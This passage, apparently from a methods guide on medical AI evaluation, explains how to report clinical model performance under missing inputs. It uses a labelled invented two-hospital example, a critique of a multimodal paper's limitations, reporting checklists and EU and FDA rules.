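- The moment of prediction, precise enough to apply to a record ("two hours after arrival"), and whether the evaluator used the time staff collected each input or the time it reached the system.
- The test patients: where and when they were treated, how many records the evaluator started with and how many each exclusion removed. Patients excluded for incomplete records need a line of their own.
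- The data already missing before any deletion, as a count of patients with each pattern.
- How the evaluator drew the masks. This includes the unit of deletion (one ECG lead or the whole ECG), the rate, any dependence on the patient, and the rule for records that lost every input. The share of patients with each number of missing inputs makes the rate comparable with other studies.
- Whether the developers trained the model with the same kind of masks, and up to what rate.
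- Results for each pattern, and for each patient group within the common patterns, with the number of patients and outcomes behind each figure.
- Calibration (how closely predicted risks match observed rates) and the number of missed cases at the threshold the hospital would use, as well as AUROC. A model can keep its AUROC when an input disappears and still stop raising alarms.
- Intervals that reflect the number of test patients as well as the variation between training runs.
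- The kinds of missing data that the evaluator did not test, described specifically. "Gaps that depend on how ill the patient looked" is more useful to a clinician than "MNAR".

### Three overclaims and their corrections

The claims on the left are invented. The figures in the first two corrections come from the example of two hospitals that each lack half their CT scans, and those in the third come from Palo and colleagues' corruption sweep.

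| Overclaim | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| "The model is robust to 50% missing data." | "Deleting the CT at random from half of 1,000 patients, all of whom had one, raised the error rate from 5.2% to 9.0%. The test did not cover gaps that depend on the patient's condition." |
| "Performance holds under real-world missingness." | "Hiding the CT from 90% of severe and 40% of mild patients, as at Hospital B, gave an error rate of 11.2%. This assumes that unscanned patients resemble scanned patients of the same severity." |
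| "The model tolerates corrupted laboratory results." | "AUROC was 0.758 with real laboratory values, 0.769 with random ones and 0.766 with none. The values added nothing measurable on this task, so the test cannot show how the model would handle errors in results it relies on." |

The first correction removes the word "robust" because whether it applies depends on how much loss a hospital would accept. A rise of 3.8 percentage points might be tolerable in a tool that sorts a reading list but unacceptable in one that sends patients home.

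Corrections like these are most useful in the abstract, which is often all that a busy reader sees. The abstract of Palo and colleagues is a good example, because it reports both that their model had an advantage when inputs were missing and that its reliability weights failed under severe damage.

### A sample report

The sample below covers both example hospitals. For the lines on missed cases, we assume the model's task is to identify patients with severe disease, so an error on a severe patient is a missed case and an error on a mild patient is a false alarm. We invented the dates, the moment of prediction and the training details, and rounded the patient counts.

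| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of prediction | Two hours after arrival, using the time each result reached the system | Same |
| Test patients | 1,000 consecutive arrivals, January to June 2026, no exclusions | Same |
| CT already missing | 500 patients: 20 of 200 severe, 480 of 800 mild | 500 patients: 180 of 200 severe, 320 of 800 mild |
| Masks in training | CT deleted at random from 30% of records | Same |
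| **Real incomplete records** | | |
| Error rate (95% interval) | 6.8% (5.2–8.3%) | 11.2% (9.3–13.2%) |
| Error rate with a CT | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Error rate without a CT | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| Severe cases missed (95% interval) | 26 of 200, or 13% (8–18%) | 74 of 200, or 37% (30–44%) |
| Missed with a CT | 18 of 180 | 2 of 20 |
| Missed without a CT | 8 of 20 | 72 of 180 |
| False alarms | 42 of 800 | 38 of 800 |
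| Patients flagged as severe (true number: 200) | 216 | 164 |
| **Random-drop test, p = 0.5** | | |
| Error rate on the 500 complete records | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| Same, weighted to the hospital's severity mix | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| **Not tested** | Damaged scans, other missing inputs, the live data feed, changes in who gets a CT | Same |
| **Supported claim** | On these records, the model missed 13% of severe cases | On these records, the model missed 37% of severe cases, nearly all in patients without a CT |

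Hospital B's error rate is less than twice Hospital A's, but Hospital B misses almost three times as many severe patients, while false alarms are nearly equal. Reporting only the error rate would understate the danger at Hospital B.

This model outputs only yes or no, so the number of patients it flags is a rough check of calibration. At Hospital B, it flags 18% fewer patients than are actually severe. For a model that outputs a risk, the report would instead give the average predicted risk next to the observed rate for each pattern of missing data, and add an AUROC.

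Hospital B might consider using the model only for patients who have a CT, but there is little evidence to support this. Only 20 severe patients had a CT, and the model missed two of them (10%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 32%).

The random-drop rows come last because they are the easiest to misread. Hospital B's estimated error rate is 5.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 8%, which does not include the real error rate of 11.2%. An interval accounts for the uncertainty from having few patients, but not for the error from testing the wrong patients.

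### A candid limitations statement

*Lluna* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example for authors who have only run deletion tests. Its method combines separate pretrained models, one or more for each kind of input, and still works when some inputs are missing. Two of its eight test datasets are medical, one for detecting heart murmurs and the other for predicting which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop dementia.

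The main measure in the Lluna evaluation, Mean-Missing, is the unweighted average score over every combination of inputs except the complete and empty ones. A random-drop test at p = 0.5 also gives every combination equal weight, so it is equivalent to Mean-Missing if the evaluator excludes complete and empty records and scores each combination separately. Lluna beat the strongest rival method on all eight datasets, by an average of 4.26% in relative terms. Its balanced accuracy was 81.8% for heart murmurs, against 76.6% for the rival, and 82.2% for dementia, against 79.7%. The dementia difference is smaller than the spread between the rival's training runs (3.0 points).

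The limitations section describes the evaluation as "controlled removal of entire modalities with known availability states" and lists three conditions that need further work: partly corrupted inputs, inputs misaligned in time, and natural gaps associated with sample characteristics. From this, a hospital can tell that the results belong in the fourth row of the table of claims, the comparison of models under random gaps, and that the model always received correct information about which inputs were absent. A live system that sends an old X-ray as if it were new would not meet that condition.

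Bai and colleagues also recommend separate audits for each missingness mechanism and demographic group. They recommend that the system show users which inputs were available, so that a prediction made without a scan does not look as certain as one made with a scan.

The statement could go further. It is in an appendix that the conclusion mentions in one sentence, and some of the medical detail is in an appendix too. Combining models brings less benefit as inputs disappear, and the introduction reports that Lluna reduced this loss by 37.9%. That figure averages three fields, and in medicine the loss was almost the same with Lluna (6.47 points) as with conventional methods (6.51).

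Second, Mean-Missing gives rare patterns as much weight as common ones. In the Boston cohort of Liang and colleagues, every patient has structured data, and seven patterns lack at least one other input. Three of the seven include a chest X-ray, and together they describe 74 of the 18,707 patients with incomplete records, or 0.4%. These three patterns would receive 43% of the weight in the score. Publishing the score for each pattern, as Bai and colleagues do, lets a hospital apply its own weights.

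### What reporting guidelines ask

Journals use reporting guidelines as checklists to make sure that studies contain the necessary details, and the guideline that applies depends on the kind of study. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model, and *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging whether such a study is biased. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* lists the STARD items for studies of diagnostic tests. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) contains the CONSORT-AI extension for randomised trials of AI.

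| Guideline | What it asks about missing or poor-quality inputs |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, item 11 | "Describe how missing data were handled. Provide reasons for omitting any data" |
| TRIPOD+AI, item 20b | The "amount of missing data", overall and for each data source |
| TRIPOD+AI, item 27a | How users should assess and handle "poor quality or unavailable input data" (development studies only) |
| PROBAST+AI, question 1.3 | Whether the people included and excluded left "a representative dataset" |
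| PROBAST+AI, question 2.4 | Whether the predictors were "available at the time the model was intended to be used" |
| PROBAST+AI, question 4.3 | "Were participants with missing or censored data handled appropriately in the analysis?" |
| STARD, item 16 | "How missing data on the index test and reference standard were handled" |
| CONSORT-AI | "the handling of inputs and outputs" of the AI system |

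Most of these items concern the study's own data, while item 27a concerns the model's later use. None of TRIPOD+AI's 52 sub-items or PROBAST+AI's 18 questions on model evaluation covers how the evaluators simulated missing data. An author who discarded every incomplete record and then deleted inputs at random could satisfy item 11 with one sentence about the discarded records, without describing the random deletion. Item 27a is the most relevant to a hospital, but it does not apply to a study that only tests an existing model, which is the kind a hospital is most likely to run.

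STARD-AI extends STARD to AI tests. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it keeps STARD's core principles and adds emphasis on data sources, data preparation, external evaluation and fairness. A description of the masks would fit under data preparation.

Authors can add the missing details without waiting for a new checklist, because Collins and colleagues describe their items as a minimum. They can report the masks under item 7, on data preparation, and the results for each missing-data pattern under item 23a, which covers performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups.

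An assessor can still detect a misleading random-drop test with the PROBAST+AI questions. For Hospital B's complete records, the answer to question 1.3 is clearly "no", because 4% of the tested patients have severe disease, compared with 20% of all patients. Moons and colleagues let the assessor decide whether a "no" makes the whole study unreliable, and they note that bias can make a model look better or worse than it is. The random-drop scores on complete records are too optimistic at Hospital B and too pessimistic at Hospital A.

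In trials, the criteria for accepting inputs matter as much as those for accepting patients. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* gives the example of an AI system that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays, for which authors should report the required image quality as well as the patients' ages. Readers can then distinguish a system that works only in ideal conditions from a more robust one. If a trial excluded blurred X-rays, the measured accuracy applies only to patients with clear ones, and the report should give the number excluded.

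Authors do not always follow reporting checklists. *TRIPOD statement* compared prediction studies from before and after the original TRIPOD checklist and found that the share reporting missing data rose from 59% to 71%, but the share that did not explain why data were missing also rose, from 84% to 95%. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* compared trials of generative AI in medicine with CONSORT-AI and found that none reported how it handled poor-quality or missing inputs. The review attributes some omissions to authors who ignored existing requirements and others to a checklist that does not suit generative systems.

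### What regulators ask

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and lists backup plans as one way to do this. A summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which is not legally binding, adds that solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

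These paragraphs set no drop rate, pattern or test for missing inputs. Their wording fits a broken data feed, which is clearly a fault, better than a CT that a doctor reasonably decided not to order, which is neither an error nor a fault. A provider could therefore test device failures thoroughly, declare one accuracy figure from complete records and leave out patients whose doctors ordered fewer tests. Whatever the law requires, a hospital can ask in its contract for accuracy under each pattern of missing data.

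The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement. The later date applies to most clinical models that count as medical devices.

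Even then, Article 15 may not apply in full. Where the law for a sector such as medical devices already has similar requirements for AI, the European Commission can limit the AI Act's duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Commission has until 2 August 2028, the day the product duties begin, to adopt the act that clarifies these rules. The Commission must also ask European standards bodies for technical standards that cover the AI Act and product law together. A test for missing inputs would fit well in such a standard.

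The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions in January 2025. It covers devices from design to monitoring after sale and recommends that manufacturers report performance in subgroups of patients as well as overall. Patients who lack a particular input could be one of those subgroups.

### When authors have no incomplete records

Researchers may be unable to meet all of these standards. Public datasets often contain only patients with every input, hospitals rarely release raw records, and a developer may have no access to the target hospital. These limits are a fair reason not to run every test, but they do not justify calling the result "real-world". The first four claims in the table need only complete records.

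A dataset is often complete because the researchers excluded patients with incomplete records. Bui and colleagues, for instance, used fewer than a fifth of the heart ultrasound studies whose patients also had an ECG on record. Where the outcome is known, researchers can run the model on excluded records like these and report the result separately.

Authors with only complete records can still publish something that a hospital can use, which is the model's error rate for each patient group under each pattern. The hospital then combines these with its own figures:

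error = Σ_g s_g Σᵣ π(r | g) L(r, g),

where s_g is the share of the hospital's patients in group g, π(r | g) is the share of that group with pattern r, and L(r, g) is the published error rate. The model in the two-hospital example has four such rates. With and without a CT, it is wrong for 10% and 40% of severe patients, and for 4% and 6% of mild ones. Suppose that in a third hospital 30% of patients are severe, and that the CT is missing for 20% of severe patients and 50% of mild ones. The expected error is

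0.3 × (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%) + 0.7 × (0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 6%) = 8.3%.

The third hospital can make this estimate without sending data to the developer or receiving images from it. The estimate assumes that the hospital's unscanned patients resemble the developer's scanned patients of the same severity. The hospital can also calculate how much that assumption matters. For every 10 points the model does worse than the published 40% on the hospital's unscanned severe patients, the overall error rises by 0.6 points.
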